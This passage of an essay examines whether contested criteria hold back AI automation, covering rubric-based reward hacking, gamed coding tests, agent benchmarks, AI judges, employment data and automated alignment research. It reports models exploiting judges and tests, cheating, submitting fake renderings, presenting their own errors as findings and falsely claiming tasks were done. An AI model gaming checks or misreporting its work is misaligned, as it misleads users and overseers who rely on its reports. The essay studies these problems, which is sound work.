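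But a better judge did not solve the whole problem. The panel compared the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained by the strong judge, and preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric but the original on 78.4% without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

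Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics are part of the cause. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and about 9% depended on avoiding faults or on the judge checking whether a claim was true. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not change the weights to see whether quality recovered.

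Different priorities could explain part of the split between the two ways of judging. A specialist may want the longer, more complete answer, while a worried patient wants the short one, and judges without a rubric have to decide how to balance completeness against brevity. But the drop in factual correctness is hard to justify for either reader.

The panel's three models could also have biases of their own. They agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, which only partly answers this objection. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The study deliberately introduced a fault in the judge by adding a bonus to the normal rubric score whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as praising itself. In six of the eight combinations tested,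 the model learned to exploit the bonus while its normal score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8. Training without the bonus raised this to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

### Making rubrics harder to exploit

Some of this damage is avoidable. A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcuts at every step, so a model that opens each answer with a bulleted list can satisfy "well-organized" thousands of times. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for every answer to a given question, so that a shortcut earns a reward only some of the time.

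They trained with a cheap judge and tracked quality with a stronger one that cost 20 times as much. With the full rubric, the stronger judge's score in medicine peaked around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. The results for their largest model, which had 8 billion parameters, were:

| Stronger judge's score | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric, at its peak | 31.2% | 67.5% |
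| Full rubric, average of steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| Half the criteria dropped, average of steps 400–600 | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria hardly changed the peak and only slowed the later decline. In science, the score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points under the full rubric. Yang and colleagues also show that random removal keeps the criteria's average influence in the same proportions. The method therefore preserves the rubric writer's priorities and doesn't resolve any dispute over them.

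Adding criteria gradually seems to work better still. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to write short stories under a rubric that gained a new criterion every 100 steps, with the newest criterion carrying half the weight. A frozen copy of the original model judged the stories by comparing them in pairs rather than scoring each one. On a fiction test judged by GPT-5.2, the trained model beat the original 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on the whole rubric from the start.

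The researchers chose 100 steps after experimenting with training on a single criterion, such as plot coherence. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

This study also provides some of the best evidence that judged training can improve the work itself, because people evaluated the results. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, compared with the roughly 38% expected if each had picked the trained model's story at random 70.5% of the time. The annotators evidently shared much of their standard, even for fiction, which people often treat as a matter of taste. Readers with other backgrounds might share less of it.

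### Gamed tests

Verifiable rewards do not prevent hacking, because a test is also an imperfect measure of what people want. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes two ways tests for programming tasks fail. They can pass wrong solutions, so training reinforces bad work, or reject correct ones, so training punishes good work. Hacking is a special case of the first failure, in which the model searches for a way to pass without solving the problem.

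How readily a model games its reward can depend on a small part of its earlier training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) rewards models for passing tests on a number puzzle and separately checks whether their mathematics is correct. It first trained some models on worked examples, about 1% of which contained cheating. After a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, the larger of these models cheated on the tests nearly 100% of the time. Models that had not seen the examples did not converge on cheating. The cheating also carried over to other programming tests.

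*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested leading commercial coding models on 20 difficult repair tasks from large software projects. Nearly every model tried at least once to find the existing solution instead of working one out.

Verifiable rewards make hacking easier to prove. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) converts written policies into programs that can score each answer exactly, then trains small models with deliberately faulty versions of those programs. The researchers can compare the faulty reward with the exact one for every answer. People may still think a policy is bad, but they have no reason to argue about whether an answer follows it.

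### When people can agree that the score was wrong

If a program passes its tests without solving the problem, the developer who trained the model, the customer who runs the program and the engineer who wrote the tests would all agree that it failed. Once they discover what happened, they can fix the test and train the model again. Much of the hacking under rubric rewards is similar, since nobody wants an answer to get credit for a side effect it never mentions.

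Suppose a company trains a system to make release decisions by the owner's standard, and the system releases the product in the earlier example. The owner thinks the system works as intended, while the customers' advocate thinks it has learned to score well by imposing risks on other people. They agree on everything the system did, so they could not determine which description is right by inspecting its training.

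Gao and colleagues' curve shows what this does to the measurement of hacking. Their method needs a gold score, and here there are two. Suppose the owner's is the one in the example above, with α at 1 and β at 0.25, while the advocate's has an α of 0.6 and a β of 0.3:

| Answers to choose from | Owner's gold score | Advocate's gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 148 | 1.00 | 0 |
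| 60,000 | 0.66 | −1.10 |

The owner and the advocate both benefit from choosing among 6 answers instead of taking the first. Going from 6 to 148 answers helps the owner but hurts the advocate, so they disagree about whether it is progress or hacking. Going beyond 148 hurts both, so they can agree that the optimization has gone too far despite their different priorities.

Techniques that reduce reward hacking help with the last stage but not the middle one. A more accurate judge of the owner's standard would let training continue longer before the owner's score fell, which could leave the advocate worse off than a poor judge would.

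Efforts to repair rubrics meet the same limit. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one AI model to write bad answers that satisfy every criterion and another to revise the rubric until it catches them. In one of its examples, a rubric that checks only the name of the capital gives full marks to an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia. The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, about three percentage points more than rubrics from the best rival method. They also led to the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons of trained models.

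Before each rubric repair, a judge model has to confirm that the answer contains a serious defect. This is easy when the answer puts Paris in Asia. But if the supposed defect is that a contract gives up too much protection to get a quick signature, the cautious lawyer would confirm it and the commercial lawyer would not. The judge model's decision would have to favor one lawyer's view, and the repaired rubric would then enforce that view more thoroughly.

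### Whether skills carry over from checkable tasks

Developers could avoid some of these difficulties if models trained on checkable tasks also became better at judged ones. Karpathy thinks this kind of generalization is largely a matter of luck. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured it by training copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 questions each, varying only the type of question and the type of reward.

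In the table below, MATH500 is a set of math problems with known answers. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard contain open-ended requests and are scored by how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference model's. The mixed subjects are mostly scientific, and their questions have reference answers.

| Training questions | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
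| None | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Automatic check | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Preference | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Mixed subjects | Automatic check | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mixed subjects | Preference | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Conversation | Preference | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Skills carried over in both directions, but more from conversation to mathematics than the reverse. Training on conversation with a preference reward improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training on checkable mathematics produced about 45% of the improvement that conversation training achieved on AlpacaEval 2, and about 71% on Arena-Hard. More checkable questions did not close the gap. An earlier model trained from the same starting point on 46 times as many mixed questions scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

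The choice of reward made little difference on mathematical questions and a larger difference on questions covering mixed subjects. Yin and colleagues suggest that a preference reward needs questions whose good answers can differ in more than their conclusion.

These figures may overstate how well training on checkable tasks prepares a model for judged work. The starting model had not been trained as an assistant, so some of its early improvement on open-ended requests may have come from simply learning to give complete answers. Judge models scored the open-ended tests, and their preferences may resemble the reward model's, which would raise the scores of the versions trained on preferences. The main pattern held for the other small models tested, but the researchers did not test one near the size of the leading systems.

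Even if skills learned from problems with right answers transferred perfectly, they would help only with the parts of a task that also have right answers. Training on mathematics problems could help a model estimate the chance of a failed release, but the model would still need people's preferences or an instruction to learn how heavily to weigh harm to customers.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies how contested the criteria are while holding task difficulty fixed. The comparison between mathematics and conversation changes both, along with answer length and the reliability of the score.

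Motwani and colleagues come closest to testing whether agreement on the criteria affects improvement, because they also trained and tested their method on HealthBench, both in full and on a subset whose criteria several medical professionals had validated. With the gradually expanding rubric, the model improved by 14.6% on the full set and 25.4% on the validated subset. With an ordinary fixed rubric, it improved by 8.3% on the full set and 7.5% on the subset. Greater agreement therefore went with a larger improvement only under the expanding rubric. The two sets also contain different criteria, which may be easier or harder to satisfy, and doctors who accept a criterion may still disagree about how much it should count.

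A cleaner test could use release decisions, since the arithmetic is equally hard whatever weight a person gives to harm. Researchers could train one model with judges who all give harm a weight of 1, a second with judges who all give it a weight of 3, and a third with an even mixture of the two. Each model would get the same cases and the same number of scores. The two weights would lead to different decisions in some cases and the same decision in the rest. The researchers could then compare how quickly each model learned a consistent rule and how many of its decisions each group of judges called mistakes.

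## Do AI systems lag, and do people keep the work, where criteria are contested?

If contested criteria hold back automation, AI systems should do worse on contested work than on other work of similar difficulty, and people should keep doing contested work for longer. Researchers have measured AI performance on professional tasks and employment in occupations exposed to AI, but most of these measurements mix contested work with work that is only hard to check.

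### Freelance projects and the reasonable client

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) measures how often an AI agent can complete a paid freelance project well enough for a client to accept the result. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, built it. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report, the index contains 240 real projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork. They cover 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours.

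Reviewers compare each agent's work with the version that a professional produced, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The best rate has risen quickly:

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

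The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives about 21% for two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Better models account for only part of the increase. In the July round, a second agent inspected each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for repairs until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on a project, compared with $50 for the other models.

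Most of the early failures had nothing to do with contested criteria. Scale AI examined hundreds of rejected submissions from the first round and found that 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with truncated videos, missing source files or empty folders, which people would reject whatever their priorities. Another 45.6% fell below a professional standard.

However, the projects are hard to check, even for AI. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human reviewers with AI. 新智元 reports that the AI reviewers overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate nearly threefold, although they ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one 3D modeling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake renderings, which a reviewer could discover only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry.

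The index is therefore evidence against a strict version of the view that AI automates only what a machine can easily check. Within 13 months, agents went from completing one project in 40 to about two in five, on work that still needed human reviewers. The index is much weaker evidence about contested work, because a single client sets the brief for each project and the reviewers judge the result from that client's side. For example, a reviewer assessing plans for a house asks whether the client would accept them and does not consider the objections of neighbors who would lose their view.

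### Work inside research organizations

Epoch AI, whose review of automation forecasts appeared earlier, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model received a workspace, a Google account, and roughly the context that a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

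In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the rubric items that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. Epoch AI would still have rejected or revised every one of the results if an employee had submitted it, and the items the models missed may have been the harder ones, so the score does not mean they were 65% of the way to automation.

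*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six newer and older models met the employee standard either. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. But two Claude models reached contractor level at analyzing a data center.

The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment, but the failures that Hong and colleagues describe don't show that AI systems lag where criteria are contested. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answers to so short a length that 22% of runs could not return one. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Anyone who knew what had happened would call this a mistake, whatever they wanted from the research.

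It is less clear whether contested criteria explain Fable 5.1's failure at graphic design. Epoch AI gave it many examples of the organization's style, but it produced a chart crammed with information, while a human designer produced a simple one. Epoch AI decides how its charts should look, though some readers like dense ones, and the examples showed a standard that its designers share even if they could not write it down. Fable 5.1 struggled with this unstated standard, but that may change. Hong and colleagues had already removed an easier charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt.

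OpenAI has measured agents on a much larger volume of research work. In October 2026, its agents completed an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the gain may reflect better choices of task.

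Agents' success varied more by type of task than by length. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), gave success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Almost everyone accepts the criteria for both kinds of work, yet the rates differ by 54 percentage points. If agents did badly at a contested task, that would therefore not show that the dispute was the cause.

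OpenAI's definition of success creates another difficulty. In a September post with the same main title, OpenAI explained that an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and that success rates included only tasks where the company could establish what had happened. Suppose a team delegates 100 tasks. Agents succeed at 40 of the 80 with a clear outcome, and the other 20 are choices the team still disagrees about. The published rate would be 50% however the agents handled those 20.

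People at OpenAI still set research priorities, decide which ideas to pursue, and choose whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text agents produced in August. That share is a poor measure of who makes decisions, because an agent can write thousands of lines of code to carry out a plan that fits in a paragraph. Researchers the company interviewed did complain about the agents' judgment. They credited people with the ideas they sampled from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that researchers would keep their advantage in ideas.

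| Measurement | Who set the standard | Main reason the work is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Reviewers standing in for one client | Cost of opening and inspecting the files |
| Epoch AI's tasks | The employer | Unstated standards |
| OpenAI's success rates | A classifier, where the outcome was clear | Cost and delay |

All three measurements cover work for which one party could reasonably set the standard. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but it excludes the cases that would test whether contested criteria matter.

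### AI systems as judges

Lawyers disagree about what good judging is. Formalists think a judge should apply the law no matter what the parties are like. Others think a judge should sometimes soften a harsh result, and that the law depends on judges doing so. People can disagree about this even when they know everything about a case.

In an experiment reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave American federal judges 55 minutes each to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. They independently varied whether a precedent supported or opposed the lower court's decision and whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the decision differed by about 45 percentage points between the two defendants. The judges' written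 reasons did not mention the defendants' personal characteristics.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, which was the opposite of the result for judges but matched what earlier researchers had found among law students. They then tried several prompts meant to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked.

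In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran used a newer model, GPT-5, and a different case, which came from an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Spamann with 61 federal judges. The judges had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. Klerman and Spamann varied which side the law favored, which side was more sympathetic, and whether the governing law was a firm rule or a flexible standard. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, as did another model, Gemini 3 Pro, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favored the sympathetic side.

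A formalist would conclude that AI already judges better than people. Someone who values discretion could reply that AI judges badly because it follows the law without exception. Posner and Saran leave open whether models become better or worse judges as they become more formalist.

An imaginary set of 100 appeals makes the problem clearer. In 50 of them precedent and sympathy point to the same result, and in the other 50 they conflict. Two graders who know every fact would score the same decisions as follows:

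| | Correct, according to a formalist | Correct, according to someone who favors the sympathetic side |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows precedent | 100 | 50 |
| Always follows sympathy | 50 | 100 |

Whether the AI lags behind the human depends on who grades it. But a decision can be bad by both standards, for example if the judge misreads the precedent and also rules against the sympathetic party. Researchers could measure a real lag by counting such decisions, and a model as consistent as GPT-5 would probably make few of them.

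The 52% is also a little hard to interpret. A different answer is clearly an error under a firm rule, such as applying the law of the state where the accident happened, but under a flexible standard, such as applying the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute, a judge may have had a defensible reason for disagreeing with the researchers. Compassion does not explain the judges' departures from the law, because the judges in this experiment did not favor the sympathetic side. Some departures may have been mistakes made under time pressure.

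These experiments are small, and each covers only one dispute. The judges knew that their decisions would not send anyone to prison or cost anyone money. Still, the experiments are better evidence than the freelance projects, because the standard is in dispute. They give no sign that reaching a decision in such a case is hard for a model. GPT-4o's failure to change its approach when prompted is more of a concern for anyone who hopes to let each client or court choose its own standard, since they can't choose if the model always applies the same philosophy of judging. Newer models may follow such instructions better.

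### Weak bundles and strong bundles

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that employment depends both on whether a machine can do a task and on how much it costs to separate that task from the rest of the job. In their model, a job consists of two tasks. AI can either assist with one of them while the worker still does both, or do that task by itself and leave the worker with the other.

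In a simplified example, a worker charges $100 for a service, half for gathering a client's records and half for giving advice. If AI gathers the records alone for $10 and the worker gives the advice for $50, the job costs $60 plus the cost of handing the case from the AI to the worker. If the worker keeps both tasks and uses AI to help, the job costs $70. Splitting the job is therefore cheaper only if the handoff costs less than $10. The bundle of tasks is weak if the handoff costs less than that and strong if it costs more.

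Splitting the job halves the human work in each service, so employment falls unless customers buy at least twice as much. With a price cut of at most 40%, customers would have to be very sensitive to price to buy that much more. Garicano and colleagues therefore expect AI to displace workers from weak bundles when demand is insensitive enough to price. In the strong bundle, a person still provides the whole service and keeps more of the revenue, but the number of jobs can also shrink. If each service takes the worker only 70% as long as before, sales must rise by about 43% to keep everyone employed.

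In his essay for Silicon Continent, Garicano gives three reasons why a bundle may be strong:

- Nobody can predict which tasks a customer will need. A managing employee at a customer service firm in Hangzhou, which had used AI for two years, said that switching constantly between AI and people would cost too much.
- Doing one task makes a worker better at another. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better.
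- When several contributors produce one result, it is hard to tell who caused a failure. If AI drafts a document and a person signs it, banks and regulators still want someone to hold responsible.

Part of the travel agent's bundle of tasks was weak, because customers could easily search for flights and book hotels themselves. Employment is now more than 60% below its peak during the dot-com boom. The agents who remained moved into planning expensive and complicated trips. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Part of that increase could come from lower-paid agents leaving, which would raise the average even if nobody got a raise.

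Accountants are Garicano's example of a strong bundle. A 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of automating accountants and auditors at 94%. The United States now has 1.6 million accountants and auditors, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5% growth through 2034. It projects a 6% decline for bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks. An accountant interprets tax law for a particular client, signs an audit that a bank will rely on and takes on legal risk, while a clerk's ledger entries are easier to separate from the rest of the job.

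Neither occupation tells us much about contested criteria. A couple planning a honeymoon can set their own standard for a good trip, and accountants mostly apply rules that they did not choose. Their work can stay with people because handoffs are expensive or a law requires a signature, even when everyone agrees on what good work is. The two properties can occur in any combination:

| | Cheap to separate | Costly to separate |
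|---|---|---|
| **Agreed criteria** | Booking a flight | Reading a scan after talking to the patient |
| **Contested criteria** | Setting the weight on customers' harm, given a one-page forecast | Settling a budget dispute between teams that confide only in their manager |

The bottom left of the table matters most for employment. A company could have AI prepare the forecast for every release and pay one manager to choose the weights. A person would still make the contested decision, but nearly all the paid hours once spent on the work around it would disappear.

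A strong bundle may also weaken. In the talk that Markus' Academy summarizes, Garicano called unbundling the real threat to workers. If coordination becomes cheaper, AI can take more of the tasks and leave a much smaller job that more people can do for less pay. He also said that there is no good research yet on which bundles will survive.

### What employment figures can show

A fall in employment is easy to misread as proof that machines have taken over an occupation's most important work. As with the proofreaders mentioned earlier, machines may have taken the easier tasks instead. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over between 1980 and 2018:

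| | Change in wages | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | −13% | +175% |

Software automated accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic, while scanners and inventory systems automated the hardest part of inventory clerks' work, tracking and pricing. Autor and Thompson found that, across 303 occupations, wages rose by 18% when an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation.

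The same could happen to contested work. A labor mediator might spend most of the week on research and drafting, and the rest getting a union and an employer to accept a compromise. If AI took over the research and drafting, fewer mediators could handle the same number of disputes, and employment would fall even though people still did all of the contested work. Employment could also hold steady after a machine took over the contested part, if mediators stayed on to explain its proposals.

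The best-known evidence on recent AI and employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to compare workers of different ages in the same occupations. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in those occupations had held steady or grown. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to automate tasks. Young workers did better in occupations where people mainly used it to assist their own work.

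In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen did not find that AI had displaced workers across the economy, but they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

This pattern fits the view that contested work resists automation, since older employees are more likely to settle disputes, accept risks and decide between competing aims, but it fits several other explanations equally well. Older workers also know more about their employer, supervise others and cost more to dismiss. A firm can cut its payroll gradually by no longer hiring juniors, without firing anyone. The economists also grouped occupations by exposure to AI, so a programmer fixing an agreed bug and a manager choosing which customers to prioritize could both count as highly exposed.

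Separating out the occupations with the most contested work would not fully solve this. Congress sets the number of federal judgeships, so the number of judges would hardly change even if AI wrote every opinion. The number of managers depends on how many people a firm employs, so it could fall because AI had reduced the staff they manage. Executives score below mid-level staff on the RL Feasibility Index, but the index measures what AI might learn, and a low score can have several causes.

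Freelance markets are a useful comparison because they have fewer legal protections and less seniority. *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between types of freelance work, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. But a freelancer usually works to a client's brief, and a client who replaces the freelancer with AI still decides what the work is for. The study is therefore better evidence of who carries out the work than of who settles disputes over it.

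### A comparison that would isolate contested criteria

In 2030, a person may still decide whether a hospital should close its maternity ward. That person would probably be senior and take months to decide. The choice would depend on unrecorded conversations with doctors and local politicians, and the law would make the hospital's board answerable for it. Any of these facts could explain why no machine makes the decision, even if everyone in the town wanted the same thing from the hospital.

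Task length may be the least important of these factors outside software. 新智元 reports that programming projects that take people longer are generally harder for AI, but that this relationship broke down on the Remote Labor Index. Legal protection and missing context are harder to dismiss. The Rundown AI reports that Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline at Anthropic, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. People can evidently keep the final decision even when a test can check nearly all of the work.

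Some contested tasks are short, done by junior staff and have little legal protection, and they provide a counterexample. Social media moderators apply disputed standards for hateful speech, often within seconds. Platforms let software remove many posts without a person approving each removal, although users still disagree about where the line should be. As with video recommendations, the dispute has not prevented full automation, because a company controls the platform and can impose its rule. Such cases do not show whether the disputes slowed automation, because nobody knows how quickly it would have happened if users had agreed.

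A better test would compare two tasks that the same people do under the same conditions. For example, a town's planning officer who reviews a house extension may have to decide whether its structure is sound and whether it takes too much sunlight from the house next door. Both tasks could use the same drawings, take about an hour and require the same legal signature. People largely agree on the criteria for a sound structure, but the sunlight decision stays contested even if everyone accepts that the neighbors would lose two hours a day, because the owner wants the extra room and the neighbors want the sun.

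Researchers would first have to confirm this difference, perhaps by giving residents identical facts about each application and checking that their decisions agreed about the structure but not about the sunlight. They would also need to choose cases that AI could analyze about equally well. They could then record each year the share of each kind of decision that software made without an officer's approval. If the sunlight decisions lagged, neither the officers' seniority nor the length of the work could explain it. A town might still trust software less with neighbors' complaints than with beams, but that reluctance would be part of what the researchers wanted to measure.

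Changes in the law could provide a second comparison. Suppose a state requires towns with more than 20,000 people to reject any extension that costs a neighbor more than two hours of sunlight, while smaller towns keep their discretion. Researchers could compare towns just above the limit with towns just below it, which should otherwise be similar:

| Share of sunlight decisions fully automated | Before the law | Three years later |
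|---|---|---|
| Towns just above 20,000 | 10% | 50% |
| Towns just below 20,000 | 10% | 20% |

In this invented result, automation rises by 40 percentage points in towns where the law fixed the criterion and by 10 in the other towns. The 30-point difference would estimate how much an unsettled criterion had held automation back. Residents would disagree just as strongly in both groups of towns, so the result would support the view that institutions can settle criteria and then automate. If automation rose equally in both groups, the lack of a legally fixed criterion was probably not the obstacle.

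The researchers would also need to track the officers' hours and the neighbors' appeals. If each automated decision led to an appeal that took an officer a day to hear, people would be doing more of the contested work than before, even though the software made the first decision.

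## Contested criteria in AI alignment and decisions about AI risk

Suppose a city gives an AI system control of its water supply during a drought. If the system learns to make contamination readings look low without cleaning the water, it fails to provide the clean water that everyone in the city wants. Now suppose it keeps the water clean but follows the water company's instructions to send most of it to farms, leaving households with two hours of water a day. It has done exactly what the company intended, but it serves only one of the parties with a claim on the water.

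Independent sensors would help with the contaminated water because they would expose the false readings, and the company, the farmers and the households would all want the system fixed. Sensors do much less for the households in the other case, who already know how little water they are getting.

Whether contested criteria change the alignment problem depends on how alignment is defined. If it means that an AI system reliably does what its operator intends, disputes among other people don't change the technical problem. If it means that the system acts as people in general intend, technical work alone is not enough, because somebody still has to choose among incompatible intentions. Progress on reliable obedience can make that choice more important, since an obedient system gives more power to whoever instructs it. The technical problem still matters, because even a fair choice would be useless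 if the system ignored it.

### Three kinds of research

Alignment research is a useful test case because its researchers largely share a goal. Hardly anyone wants an AI system that secretly works against its operators. If this research proves hard to automate, disagreement about goals is probably not the main reason.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides research by how people evaluate it:

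| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | They see whether a clear measure improved | Much of the work on making AI more capable |
| Normal science | They use experiments, testable predictions or proofs | Physics, biology, mathematics, much of alignment research |
| Conceptual research | They mostly have to think about it | Philosophy, futurism, some political debate, part of alignment research |

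Normal science includes testing whether a model that is honest about easy questions stays honest about hard ones. Arguing about whether the result will hold for a far more capable model is closer to conceptual research. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. People have a much weaker record of reaching consensus on conceptual questions.

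That weak record has more than one cause. Philosophers might still disagree about how much future generations matter after settling every fact. Researchers also disagree about whether an honesty test will work on a more capable model, but that question has a factual answer. Like that question, most conceptual questions in alignment research seem to have answers that nobody has a safe way to find.

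### How automated research could create false confidence

Many researchers hope to hand alignment research over to AI agents in stages. Each agent would help people judge whether its successor is safe, continuing up to systems far more capable than people. At each stage, researchers would estimate the probability that the next agent is not scheming, meaning not strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

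In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the research. Their argument starts from tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, and two of these matter most.

One task with contested criteria is deciding what a test shows. Researchers can't put a powerful agent in a position to do serious harm just to see what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how relevant the results are to the real case.

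The other is combining evidence. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten papers each find evidence that a new agent isn't scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose researchers begin by thinking that the agent is as likely to be scheming as not, and then give it ten tests. An agent that isn't scheming always passes, while a scheming agent has a 50% chance of passing each test. If *s* is the chance that a scheming agent passes all ten, then after ten passes:

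*probability of scheming = s ÷ (1 + s)*

If the tests are independent, *s* is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If there is also a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would pass every test, *s* rises to about 0.101 and the probability of scheming to about 9%. Ninety more tests based on the same theory would hardly lower that probability.

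People make these mistakes without any help from AI. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the mistakes may be harder to find in automated research:

- Training on human approval favors research that looks right, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. This is reward hacking on work that nobody can reliably check.
- Agents make unfamiliar mistakes. One might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so alert the model it is testing.
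- Agents that share training data and weights (the numbers that make up a model) are likely to make the same errors.
- Agents can produce far more research than people can review carefully, with more hidden connections between the results.
- Some of the arguments may be too hard for any person to follow.

In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light traveled through a medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to abandon it. Being wrong about the aether for decades did little harm, but an overoptimistic safety estimate could lead a company to deploy a dangerous agent before anyone found the mistake.

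Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. They concede that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. The figures show that agents can produce misleading work when a task is too hard for them, but not that the work would fool a careful reviewer.

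### Starting with the research that people can check

The strongest reply to the paper is in an earlier essay, where Carlsmith argues that developers can automate alignment research in stages. They can begin with research that people can evaluate through experiments or proofs, then have the automated researchers do a huge amount of work on ways to evaluate the rest.

People can also evaluate the process that produced a piece of research. If an agent has done careful work on thousands of problems with known answers, and experiments show that its habits carry over to unfamiliar problems, people have a reason to trust its work on a question nobody can check. Commercial incentives may help too, because companies that want to automate other sciences will need better ways to evaluate research. The difficulty of evaluating research could also slow the automation of research that makes AI more capable,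 which would give alignment researchers more time. Carlsmith concludes that people have "a real shot", but cautions that mistakes may matter less in other fields than in alignment and that the solutions may come too late.

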